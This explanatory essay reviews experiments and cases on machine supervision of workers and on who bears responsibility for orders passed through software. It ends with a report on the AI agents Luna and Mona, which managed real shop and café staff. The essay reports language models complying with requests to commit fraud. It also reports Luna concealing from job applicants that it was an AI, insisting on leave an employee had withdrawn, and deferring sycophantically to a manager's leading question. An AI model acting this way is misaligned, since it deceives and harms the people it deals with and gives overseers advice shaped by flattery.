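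The students believed that humans use more discretion than machines, which may explain the result. They might expect a human auditor to overlook a small exaggeration but not a large one. They might expect a program to treat every mismatch alike, so anyone who lies at all might as well report a six. The experiment did not test this explanation. Students probably did not think the machine was easier to fool, because most of them rated humans as more prone to error.

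Employers sometimes keep detection rules secret so that workers can't exploit them. In Paderborn, when a machine did the checking, secrecy raised the average report from 3.17 to 4.16, which would add about €15 to a winner's claim. Disclosure also had a drawback, since 39% of the students facing the machine made smaller exaggerations when they knew that these carried less risk. A company that discloses that its software checks mileage claims and punishes large overstatements more heavily could still find many claims slightly too high.

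### Resistance and goodwill

Workers may prefer to be monitored by a machine for the same reason they lie to it more easily: they worry less about being judged. In five experiments, Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found that people accepted having their behaviour tracked at work more readily when only technology did it, partly for this reason and partly because they felt they would have more autonomy. But Protte and Mir Djawadi cite evidence from Schlund and Zitek (2024) that people view algorithmic surveillance more negatively than human surveillance.

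The purpose of the tracking may explain some of the disagreement. Raveendhran and Fast argue that people accept tracking more easily when it feels like feedback than when it feels like control. They also studied tracking without human involvement, whereas workplace software often sends reports to a manager. Workers who know that a manager will read the report have little reason to feel less judged. People may also accept surveillance without working hard under it. If they welcome a machine because they feel less judged by it, they may also feel less of the discomfort that keeps them working.

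A machine that criticises people might also provoke them. In *When your boss is a robot*, Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) had a robot supervise 179 students at an Asian university as they answered obscure questions about football and played a passing game. The robot told all of them that they were performing very badly and pulling their team down, however well they did. Half of the students had a robot named Paul, with an animated face and a man's voice, while the rest had one named Robot 17,541, with a blank screen and a mechanical voice. Students could then divert power from the robot by turning a knob numbered from 1 to 7, having read that 7 would put it into something "like a coma".

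Students who met Paul rated robots as more capable of thinking and planning. Those who gave higher ratings tended to feel more abused by the criticism, and those who felt more abused turned the knob further. The estimated effect through this chain was 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. But the correlation between the robot's humanlike design and how far students turned the knob was only 0.01, and it was 0.07 in a second experiment, in which 164 students watched the robot criticise someone else. These data support a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which states that workers are more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human.

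A humanlike design therefore made almost no overall difference to retaliation. It may have made criticism more hurtful in one way and less hurtful in another, with the two effects cancelling out. Or students who already thought robots had minds may have been quicker to take offence, whichever robot they met. Yam and colleagues did not include a human supervisor for comparison or a group that received no criticism. Some students may have turned the knob only to save electricity, because the instructions said the robot used a lot of it.

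So although contempt made people perform better on the Stroop task, a supervisor that insults people might make them concentrate more for a few minutes and cooperate less afterwards. Neither experiment followed people for long enough to find out.

Replacing a human manager with an algorithm may reduce workers' gratitude as well as their resentment. Strobel describes a laboratory experiment by Corgnet (2023) in which either a human or an algorithm chose which of two workers to dismiss. Workers generally reacted more negatively to dismissals by humans. But those who kept their jobs tended to perform better when a human had made the choice, though the difference was not significant for most tasks. People can be grateful to a manager who chose to keep them, but they have less reason to be grateful to a program that compared two output figures.

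Some people who object to a machine's judgements try to change the machine instead of working less. Ostern, Thatcher and colleagues examined this kind of resistance at Wikipedia in a January 2026 study in MIS Quarterly, described in University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss*. They analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders. Wikipedia introduced ClueBot in 2010 to automatically remove edits it judged to be vandalism. The program caught about 70% of vandalism but sometimes overruled legitimate contributors. Contributors could not alter it, but they could complain to the committee that controlled its powers. Developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell.

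This resistance improved the supervisor. An employer who sees every complaint as shirking would miss such improvements. But Wikipedia's contributors had unusual influence because they were volunteers who could leave without losing income, and the debate was public. A delivery driver with the same complaint may have nobody to take it to. The study also did not compare ClueBot with a human moderator of equal power, whom contributors might have resisted just as strongly.

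Paid workers can also object to judgements that ignore their circumstances. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), based on a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), links this lack of context to whether they comply or resist. The survey can't show that it causes resistance, since workers who already dislike a platform may judge its software more harshly. But the finding fits the complaint about performance reviews that reduce work to numbers.

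Workers can also comply with everything the software measures while taking advantage of someone else. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite an analysis of data from a ride-hailing platform by Wang and colleagues (2024), in which more intense algorithmic control led drivers to treat customers worse. Liu and colleagues (2021) found that Uber drivers were more likely than conventional taxi drivers to take profitable detours when surge pricing (higher fares at times of high demand) was in force, even though Uber's software tracked them more closely. This difference may be due to surge pricing, which makes detours more profitable, rather than to having a machine as supervisor. Because the passenger pays for the detour, a platform that takes a share of the fare has less reason to stop it than to stop a driver from wasting the company's own money.

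## Who answers for an order that passes through a machine

A ride-hailing platform's software can steer drivers into overcharging passengers. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions algorithms that were set to maximise profit and prompted drivers to relocate to trigger surge pricing artificially. Passengers paid more, but it is hard to say who cheated them, because a manager could have set that goal without thinking of the trick and a driver could have moved without knowing why.

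### The responsibility argument

Cases like this suggest an argument that machine supervisors make harmful orders more common:

1. A manager feels less responsible for a harmful order when a machine issues it.
2. A worker feels less responsible for obeying when the order comes from a machine.
3. The machine cannot bear punishment.
4. Therefore, people give and obey harmful orders more often when the orders pass through a machine.

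Suppose a delivery company could make its drivers go fast enough to endanger cyclists. Using invented numbers, the expected harm to cyclists is 60, the company gains 30, and a driver gains 10 by obeying. The manager treats the company's gain as her own and weighs it against the share of the harm she feels responsible for. If she has to give the order herself, she feels responsible for 0.6 of the harm, or 36, which is more than the gain of 30, so she doesn't give it.

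Suppose instead that she only has to enter a delivery target, and software turns it into routes and deadlines. She feels 0.3 of the harm, or 18, and enters the target. The driver sees a deadline on a screen and feels 0.1 of the harm, or 6. That is less than the 10 he gains, so he speeds up. Together, the company and the driver gain 40 and cause 60 in harm.

In this example, the manager gives the order if she feels less than half of the harm, and the driver obeys if he feels less than a sixth. Someone gets hurt only if she gives the order and he obeys it. If the driver felt a fifth of the harm, it would count as 12 to him and he would refuse. The machine therefore makes a difference only if it moves people past these thresholds, and a small drop in responsibility might change nothing.

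An expected penalty of more than 12 would also deter the manager, and one of more than 4 would deter the driver. So the argument requires both that the machine is immune to punishment and that the people on either side of it escape penalties they would otherwise have faced.

The argument also needs to compare machines with human go-betweens. Companies passed orders through foremen long before they had software, and a manager can blame a foreman. A machine creates a new hazard only if it relieves people of more responsibility than a human go-between does.

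### Managers who instruct a machine

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments on people who hand a task to a machine. The machine is the subordinate, so the results apply to the person who gives orders, not to workers who take orders from a machine.

In the first study, 597 people each watched ten die rolls in private and received one cent for every point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for which number to report for each possible roll. Others trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

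| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| Through a machine, with an exact rule | about 75% |
| Through a machine, with example reports | about 50% |
| Through a machine, with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did so, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

People who had to spell out every lie to the machine still cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Honesty fell much further when people did not have to state the lie. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest, which is weaker for someone who has only asked for profit. A person who turned the dial halfway might not have thought of it as cheating, although the only way to make more money from a die roll is to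 misreport it, and new labels on the dial did not change the result.

Only people instructing a machine used the dial, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in honesty was due to the machine and how much to the vague instruction. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask the machine for significantly more cheating than the human. The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which people earned money and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of the income and the human to declare 85.0%, a significant but small difference.

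The machine had a clearer effect when people could instead pick a subordinate by its record. They preferred dishonest subordinates, whether human or machine, but were more willing to choose a completely dishonest one if it was a machine.

These results support only a narrower claim, that managers probably feel freer to ask for something wrong when they can name a goal and leave the method open. They can do this with people too, for instance by demanding a sales figure without asking how the staff will reach it. But management software usually runs on targets, such as deliveries per hour, so it regularly puts managers in the position of the person with the dial.

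The same experiments also show that a company loses some protection against fraud when it replaces human subordinates with language models. The researchers paid 975 people to follow written instructions. Almost everyone followed the honest ones, but when told to cheat as much as possible, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the task. Four language models complied about 95% of the time on the die-roll task and 60% on the tax task. At these rates, if ten managers asked for outright fraud, human subordinates would commit three or four of the frauds and the models six to ten.

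Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, but a company would have to write such a ban for every task. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have followed since, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current AI agent would do.

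In an accounting experiment, people manipulated profit figures less when their subordinate was a computer program than when it was a human, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. In *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy on Managers’ Ability*, 146 people with management experience played the head of a division that was about to miss its profit target. They could make the profit look better by lowering the estimates for unpaid bills, obsolete stock and warranty claims. Half had a senior accountant who would then gather information to support their figures, and the other half had a program that would do the same.

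They also manipulated less when the subordinate had a record of following managers' instructions exactly than when it had sometimes departed from them. The researchers explain this by saying that people find it harder to blame a subordinate they feel in control of. That explanation fits the comparison between predictable and unpredictable subordinates better than the one between human and program, because on average people expected B.O.B. to follow orders no more reliably than Bob. The stakes were also imaginary, since participants received the same $3 whatever they reported.

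Both sets of experiments show that uncertainty about how a subordinate will carry out an instruction gives the manager an excuse. A manager has little such uncertainty about a program that applies fixed rules, but more about an AI agent, which finds its own way to a target.

### Sharing a decision with a machine

A manager who approves what software proposes shares the decision with it. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) tested whether people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a computer rather than with a person. The experiment took place at the University of Jena in Germany with 399 participants, mostly students.

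The decision-maker could give everyone in the group €10, or take €12 and leave €2 for a recipient who had no say. Some people decided alone. Others had a partner, and the unequal split took effect only if both chose it. The partner was either another participant or a computer that chose the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions. A third participant collected the computer's share, so the unequal split benefited the same number of people with either kind of partner.

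People then rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. According to Kirchkamp and Strobel's 2018 working paper, those who had decided alone gave ratings 14 points higher than those with a human partner. Ratings differed by only about 2 points between those with a computer partner and those with a human one, with a 95% interval from 9 points lower with the computer to 4 points higher. Sharing a decision therefore seems to make people feel less responsible, and sharing it with a computer seems to have about the same effect as sharing it with a person.

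Feeling less responsible did not clearly change what people did. Selfish choices were rarest among people who decided alone and most common among those with a human partner, but none of the differences was significant, and each group had only about 61 decision-makers. Ratings of guilt hardly differed either. The experiment gives little reason to think that real decisions closely follow ratings of responsibility. If they did, and the ratings were literal shares of the harm, a drop of 14 points would move the manager in the delivery example from 0.6 to 0.46, just far enough for her to give the order.

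The abstract of Strobel and Kirchkamp's 2017 conference version reports a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but the 2019 abstract reports none. The difference may come from a separate question about the partner's earnings. People felt about 19 points more responsible for what their partner earned when a computer made the partner's choice, which is unsurprising because the partner had no say. That question did not concern the recipient who stood to lose.

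Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible with a computer partner than with a human one. They reasoned that people would shift less responsibility onto a computer because it has no free will and cannot suffer from blame. This complicates the responsibility argument, since people may find it harder to tell themselves that a machine is to blame when it obviously cannot be punished. The results did not support the prediction, but the computer in Jena was simple and its behaviour was easy to understand. People might react differently to a system that seems to form its own judgements.

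### AI "employees" and missed errors

Some companies now encourage people to think of software as a colleague. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes one manager's company, which has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

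Boston Consulting Group's research institute ran this study with Emma Wiles of Boston University. The firm advises companies on using AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies need to reorganise their work. The paper is also preliminary. However, the researchers registered the experiment in advance and plainly report that they found no effect in their main comparisons.

Managers had 20 minutes to check five documents with deliberate errors, either job descriptions or budgets. A third read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, a third that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. The drafts were the same. Among the 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no significant average effect on any of the main outcomes.

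Managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts caught about 30% of the errors when the supposed author was ALEX-3, compared with 37% when it was described as an AI tool. In the ALEX-3 case, they also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, down from 51%, and assigned the AI system about 8 points more. Labeling the author a human employee did not have these effects.

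This result comes from one subgroup and needs to be replicated. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, there were only about 60 for each label. The label shifted blame more in this group than among other managers, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Companies with AI on their charts differ from others in many ways, though the researchers found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern.

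These limits are easy to miss. The consultancy's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but omits that this applies to a minority of managers.

Managers in the subgroup were also more likely to request a second reviewer for ALEX-3's drafts (about 72%) than for the tool's (50%). Matthew Kropp, who led the research at the consultancy, calls this "passing the buck" in an interview for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). A kinder explanation is that they had checked ALEX-3's drafts less well, and many of them were right to want somebody else to look. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting help if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them if they had caught more. In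 the subgroup, managers' requests fitted their performance better with the ALEX-3 label than with the tool label.

ALEX-3 was a subordinate, like the machines in the die-roll experiments. The study offers some evidence that managers feel less answerable for a machine's work, at least when the company treats the machine as staff. It did not test how people respond to orders from a machine.

### Workers who receive the order

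The evidence about workers mostly counts against the argument. People complied less with an AI supervisor's instruction to cut a single parent's pay than with a human supervisor's, and the robot that gave the orders from Milgram's experiment got no more obedience than a professor. Neither result suggests that people are more willing to harm somebody because a machine told them to.

People could still feel less responsible under a machine and obey it less, because they may also have less reason to obey it. Suppose half of the driver's gain of 10 comes from avoiding an awkward argument with his manager. If the order comes from an app, there is no argument to avoid, and his gain falls to 5. He then refuses, because the 0.1 of the harm he feels still counts as 6, which is more than his gain.

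How readily people obey a machine supervisor depends on how much they have to lose. Nobody could really fire the participants in the pay experiments. If an app can cut off a driver's income, he might gain 40 from obeying rather than 5, and he would obey even if he felt half of the harm. Machine supervisors may therefore have the least influence when they rely on authority alone, and at least as much as human supervisors when they control people's pay.

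### Who takes the blame

Observers can punish the people around a machine, though not the machine itself. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine than to another person. This comparison directly supports the moral hazard argument.

People sometimes disapprove of the use of a machine in itself. In a study by Gogoll and Uhl, described by Kirchkamp and Strobel, people could hand over a decision affecting somebody else to a human or to an algorithm that copied human behaviour. Only about 27% chose the algorithm, and impartial observers rewarded those who chose the human more, whatever the outcome.

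Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, found that observers punished selfish behaviour less if the person had received selfish advice than if they had received none. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human did not affect the punishment, but observers considered people more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a human, perhaps because people see AI as something to use rather than someone to listen to. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people consider AI assistants partly responsible for results, even though they strongly regard them as tools.

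Who acts last could explain why using a machine helped people escape blame in one experiment and not in the other. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, people let a machine do the harm, while in the one by Leib and colleagues, people did the harm themselves after getting advice from a machine. An order that passes through a machine supervisor involves both, because the manager delegates to the software and the worker carries out its instructions. If the results carry over, the manager would escape some of the blame and the worker would not. Neither experiment tested the whole chain, so this is a guess, but it resembles a pattern that an anthropologist has described in real accidents.

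In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and run it. One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible charges of manslaughter.

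Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A blocked filter led to an automatic shutdown, and a relief valve that should have closed again stayed open, so cooling water drained away. Operators believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline, and a presidential commission later wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

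The operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which remained full. Managers had known for weeks that the filters were causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Elish argues that focusing on the last human action hides the decisions of people who had more control, though she doesn't claim that the operators were blameless.

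She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. The operators at Three Mile Island also didn't take orders from the plant's automation. A driver who follows an app has even less room for judgement than they had, but he is just as visible when something goes wrong. If he injures a cyclist, it is clear that he was driving, but the cyclist will never see the delivery target on the app's settings page.

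Blame of this kind could deter workers, since a penalty of more than 4 was enough to stop the driver in the example. But it only works if he expects the blame and is able to refuse. If he would lose his job for refusing, he may obey and take the blame as well. The company can also replace a driver who refuses, whereas a manager who doesn't set the target prevents the harm from every driver.

### The employer's liability

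A common reply is that employers remain legally answerable for what their software does. On this view, a company cannot excuse an unlawful dismissal by blaming the program, just as it could not blame a spreadsheet. A program has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge" between the AI system that people see as responsible and the humans whom a company or a court can hold to account. Kropp also insists that a human must be responsible for the process.

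Officials have pursued companies over what their programs do. Köbis and colleagues cite two American cases from 2024. The Department of Justice sued RealPage, claiming its software helped landlords fix rents, and the Federal Trade Commission issued an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce false customer reviews. Neither case was about orders to workers, but in both the authorities treated the software's seller as responsible.

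In the delivery example, liability would change the manager's decision if she thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that a court would make the company pay for the whole harm of 60, because 0.2 × 60 is 12. That assumes she cares about the company's losses as much as its gains. If her bonus depends on this year's deliveries and the lawsuit ends after she has moved to another company, she may hardly consider the loss.

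Passing orders through a machine could make enforcement more or less likely. Köbis and colleagues point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than instructions to a person. A log can show who raised the target and when, while a spoken instruction to a foreman leaves no record. But a log that shows only a higher target doesn't prove that the manager wanted anyone to speed. The vagueness that eased people's consciences in the die-roll experiment also helps a defendant where the law requires proof of intent. It helps less where an employer has to pay regardless of intent.

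Holding the company legally liable also doesn't rule out a moral crumple zone, because the company can pay while an individual takes the blame. A court could order the delivery company to compensate the cyclist, and the driver could still lose his licence and his job for speeding while the manager who set the target keeps her job.

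## What happened when AI agents managed real employees

AI agents run two small businesses that opened in April 2026, but the legal employer of all the staff is Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. Andon Labs leaves most daily decisions to the agents. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, prints and games. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café in Stockholm.

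In a blog post quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they expect businesses like these to appear anyway and would rather run the first ones themselves while monitoring every interaction. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. Both views could be right. Most of what outsiders know about the two agents comes from Andon Labs, which chose the conversations it published.

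### What the agents controlled and what humans kept

The lab signed a three-year lease on the shop at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna then designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and communicates by e-mail, telephone and Slack, a workplace messaging service. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes Luna using Slack to assign tasks, ask for photographs of the shop and change the rota. Mona also manages its baristas through Slack, and PC Gamer reports that it often messaged them when they were off duty.

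Luna made many small decisions alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, lists orders for tinned seafood, agreements with artists and changes to employees' schedules that no human approved first. Luna still needs the lab team's approval for significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

Andon Labs guarantees the workers' pay, and its staff arrange payment when Luna cancels a shift. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a monitoring program that alerts the lab when Luna breaks its instructions, after which people can intervene through Slack. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. In the shirking model, these protections reduce the penalty for being caught shirking.

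Employees could do little when Luna was unavailable. In June, two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. Most shop assistants can make a sale without asking their manager, but nobody had authorised the employee on duty to accept cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by e-mail, and the mugs arrived broken.

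### Hiring and disclosure

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. Each lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after a single call. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that telling them would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. One man it hired told a reporter that he had been wary because of AI scams. Applicants who don't know that they would be working for a machine can't accept its authority in Simon's sense.

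According to Success, Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than a man it had hired. With so few employees, the difference could have another cause, such as experience, but a human employer would have to be able to explain it.

Mona offered one barista more pay than he had asked for, and when other baristas e-mailed before their first day to ask for a raise, it agreed. These details come from *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (roughly "I want AI to replace my boss, right now"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

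### Leave, schedules and lateness

The two agents received 26 requests for leave and approved all of them. In one case, an employee of Andon Market asked for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation. Luna asked the other employees to swap shifts, but none of them could. The employee then decided it would be better to work after all, but Luna insisted that they take the day off, and the shop stayed closed.

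Approving all 26 requests is limited evidence of unusual leniency. A manager who refused one request in ten would still approve 26 in a row about once in 15 times, and many human managers of small shops probably refuse fewer than that. The graduation is stronger evidence, because few managers would close a shop for a day to give leave to someone who had already withdrawn the request.

Luna also agreed, after a few questions, to let an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May, as the employee had asked. According to 虎嗅网, local law forbids seven consecutive days of work, and people at the lab made Luna withdraw its approval. Labour law often protects people from arrangements they would agree to, and a supervisor that grants every request does not provide that protection.

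Luna's employees arrived late 27 times without receiving a formal warning. In July, one of them told Luna that they would be half an hour late, then stopped replying and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna told them "no stress, get here safe" and recorded the incident as "no issue". By then Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, a newer model than it had used earlier in the experiment, but it still excused lateness.

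Hidden action can't explain this, because the employees announced their lateness in writing and a clock recorded when they arrived. An employer usually pays for monitoring to learn who is shirking, but Luna already had that information and did nothing. The chance of a penalty is what matters to workers, and with Luna it was close to zero even though detection was almost certain.

Luna wasn't always lenient. After seeing on the cameras that an employee was checking a phone during a quiet hour, it changed the employee handbook. When an employee who was alone in the shop wrote that they were going out and would be back soon, Luna answered "STOP, please do not leave" and told them to turn around if they had already left. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* quotes these messages, along with Luna's later note that a camera showed the shop empty with its door open. Of the published cases,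 this is the closest to the obedience experiments, because Luna gave a real employee a direct order against their wishes. However, the employee may have left before reading the order, so this isn't a clear test of obedience.

### The dismissal, step by step

Andon Labs announced on 14 August 2026 that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. The dismissal probably happened earlier, since News Anyway reports that the 91-minute delay in July came after it. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces the announcement, which gives the reason as "repeated lateness" and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web, however, identifies it as Sonnet 4.6.

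Luna had written an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning. Lateness after a warning could lead to fewer hours or dismissal.

Luna then lost track of the handbook. A language model works only with the text in its current input, so an agent that runs for months has to store older documents and retrieve them when needed. Meanwhile, the worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Once, the worker promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", and the worker clocked in at 11:08. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. The worker had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

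A manager at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it, reviewed the worker's record and proposed a documented verbal warning. It wrote that it did not think dismissal was justified yet because there was "no prior formal step on file". It offered to go further if the manager thought it was giving something too little weight.

The manager replied that people at the lab had already held formal conversations with the worker. Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian account of the case, adds that these took place offline. The manager also mentioned the worker's constant lateness, said that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and asked Luna to consider whether this was the right place for them. Luna then recommended ending the employment. Petersson later admitted that the question was a leading one.

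Luna advised giving the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to deliver it. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The Next Web also reports that Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training before this. That contradicts Luna's message, in which Luna said it had found no earlier formal step on file. If the worker received warnings, they most likely came from people at the lab.

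Petersson defended the dismissal by citing the shop's clearly stated policy, and he said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. But the policy counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna had repeatedly excused the worker. Somebody whose boss keeps answering "no problem" could reasonably conclude that coming late is allowed. The worker may have learned otherwise in the formal conversations. If so, the worker had two supervisors, and the human one was stricter than Luna.

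### Who held real authority

Andon Labs describes this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human. In the same blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it acknowledges that this was a single event and that it had to remind Luna to act. The messages suggest that Luna played an even smaller part than this account implies. A human raised the subject, supplied the fact that changed Luna's recommendation, hinted at the answer, approved it and told the worker. Luna contributed the rule, part of the attendance record and a recommendation, which was initially to give a warning.

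The lab kept formal authority to dismiss employees throughout, and in this case it probably kept real authority too. The manager seems to have already had a view, which the software adopted, so this was the reverse of a person rubber-stamping the software's decision.

Luna was arguably free to disagree with the manager. It had been cautious at first, and the news of earlier conversations was a legitimate reason to reconsider, because its own policy allowed dismissal only after a warning. A person running the shop who heard the same news from head office might well have changed their mind too, but they could have asked the worker what was said or asked for notes. The published messages don't show that Luna did either, so it relied on the manager's word.

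Luna's leniency and its decision to dismiss may both come from a tendency to agree with whoever is writing to it. It granted leave when employees asked for it, and decided on dismissal after a manager hinted at it. This explanation fits less well with the order not to leave the shop, or with the graduation, when Luna insisted on leave that the employee no longer wanted. But if an AI manager does tend to agree with its latest correspondent, the person with the most access to it has real authority, whatever their official position.

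Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, and its announcement says most would have done the same as Luna. This makes it less likely that the outcome was a quirk of Claude Opus 4.8. But if the replay included the manager's leading question, it tested whether models agree to a dismissal once a human has suggested it, not whether they would notice the lateness themselves, which Luna had failed to do. The lab could learn more by replaying the same attendance record with one manager who hints that the worker should go, one who hints that the worker should stay, and one who only asks for a review. If the models' recommendations followed the hints, the human managers would be making the decision.

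The lab ran a similar comparison for hiring, based on a case in which Luna wanted to hire an applicant despite a muddled CV and a missed interview. Across 21 simulated tests, about two thirds of the responses treated the muddled CV as a sign of long experience. This suggests that a tendency to judge people favorably is common among models.

For everyday decisions, real authority was more divided. Luna changed schedules and granted leave without asking anyone, and its approval took effect unless the lab noticed a problem. Mona could place orders for the café, but what happened next depended on the baristas, who often knew more than their manager did. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had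 to point out that the eggs would probably explode.

The language of the announcement also shifts responsibility. "An AI boss has fired a human employee" attributes to the machine a decision that a human prompted, approved and carried out. This is the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the machine could absorb blame that belongs to people. On the shop's website, Luna writes that if the store fails, the failure is its own. But Luna would lose nothing, since the lab would lose the money and the employees would lose their jobs. Andon Labs did publish the prompts that show its own part in the decision, which an ordinary employer would have little reason to do.

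### How much money the shop lost

Reports differ about the losses partly because they refer to different dates. bzh.life relays an early Bloomberg figure of about $13,000. By August, the shop's bank balance had fallen by $38,814, from $100,000 in March to $61,186, according to figures from Time that NDTV reports. The dismissal can't have caused these losses, because the shop had been losing money from the start and most of the losses came before the lab announced the dismissal. The headline of OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, wrongly presents them as a result of it.

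The bank balance is the most reliable figure available, but it doesn't measure the shop's loss exactly. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, almost exactly the amount the balance fell. If the lab pays the rent from another account, the shop has cost about twice that. Unsold stock is still worth something, which reduces the loss.

Andon Labs attributes the fall in the balance partly to soft management, according to Profile.ru, but leniency about attendance can account for only a little of it. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. If the shop took in that much over an eight-hour day, and each of the 27 late arrivals closed it for a full hour, the lost sales would come to about $1,700. Adding the day of the graduation brings the total to about $2,200, less than 6% of the fall.

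Buying and selling were probably bigger problems. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying a September report from the news site SFGATE, describes a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy. The café was struggling too. When Daily Sabah ran the Associated Press report in *Meet Mona*, the café had taken in more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

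### What the employees said

A part-time employee who had worked at Andon Market since it opened told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had. He described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". A colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna could not run the shop at a profit.

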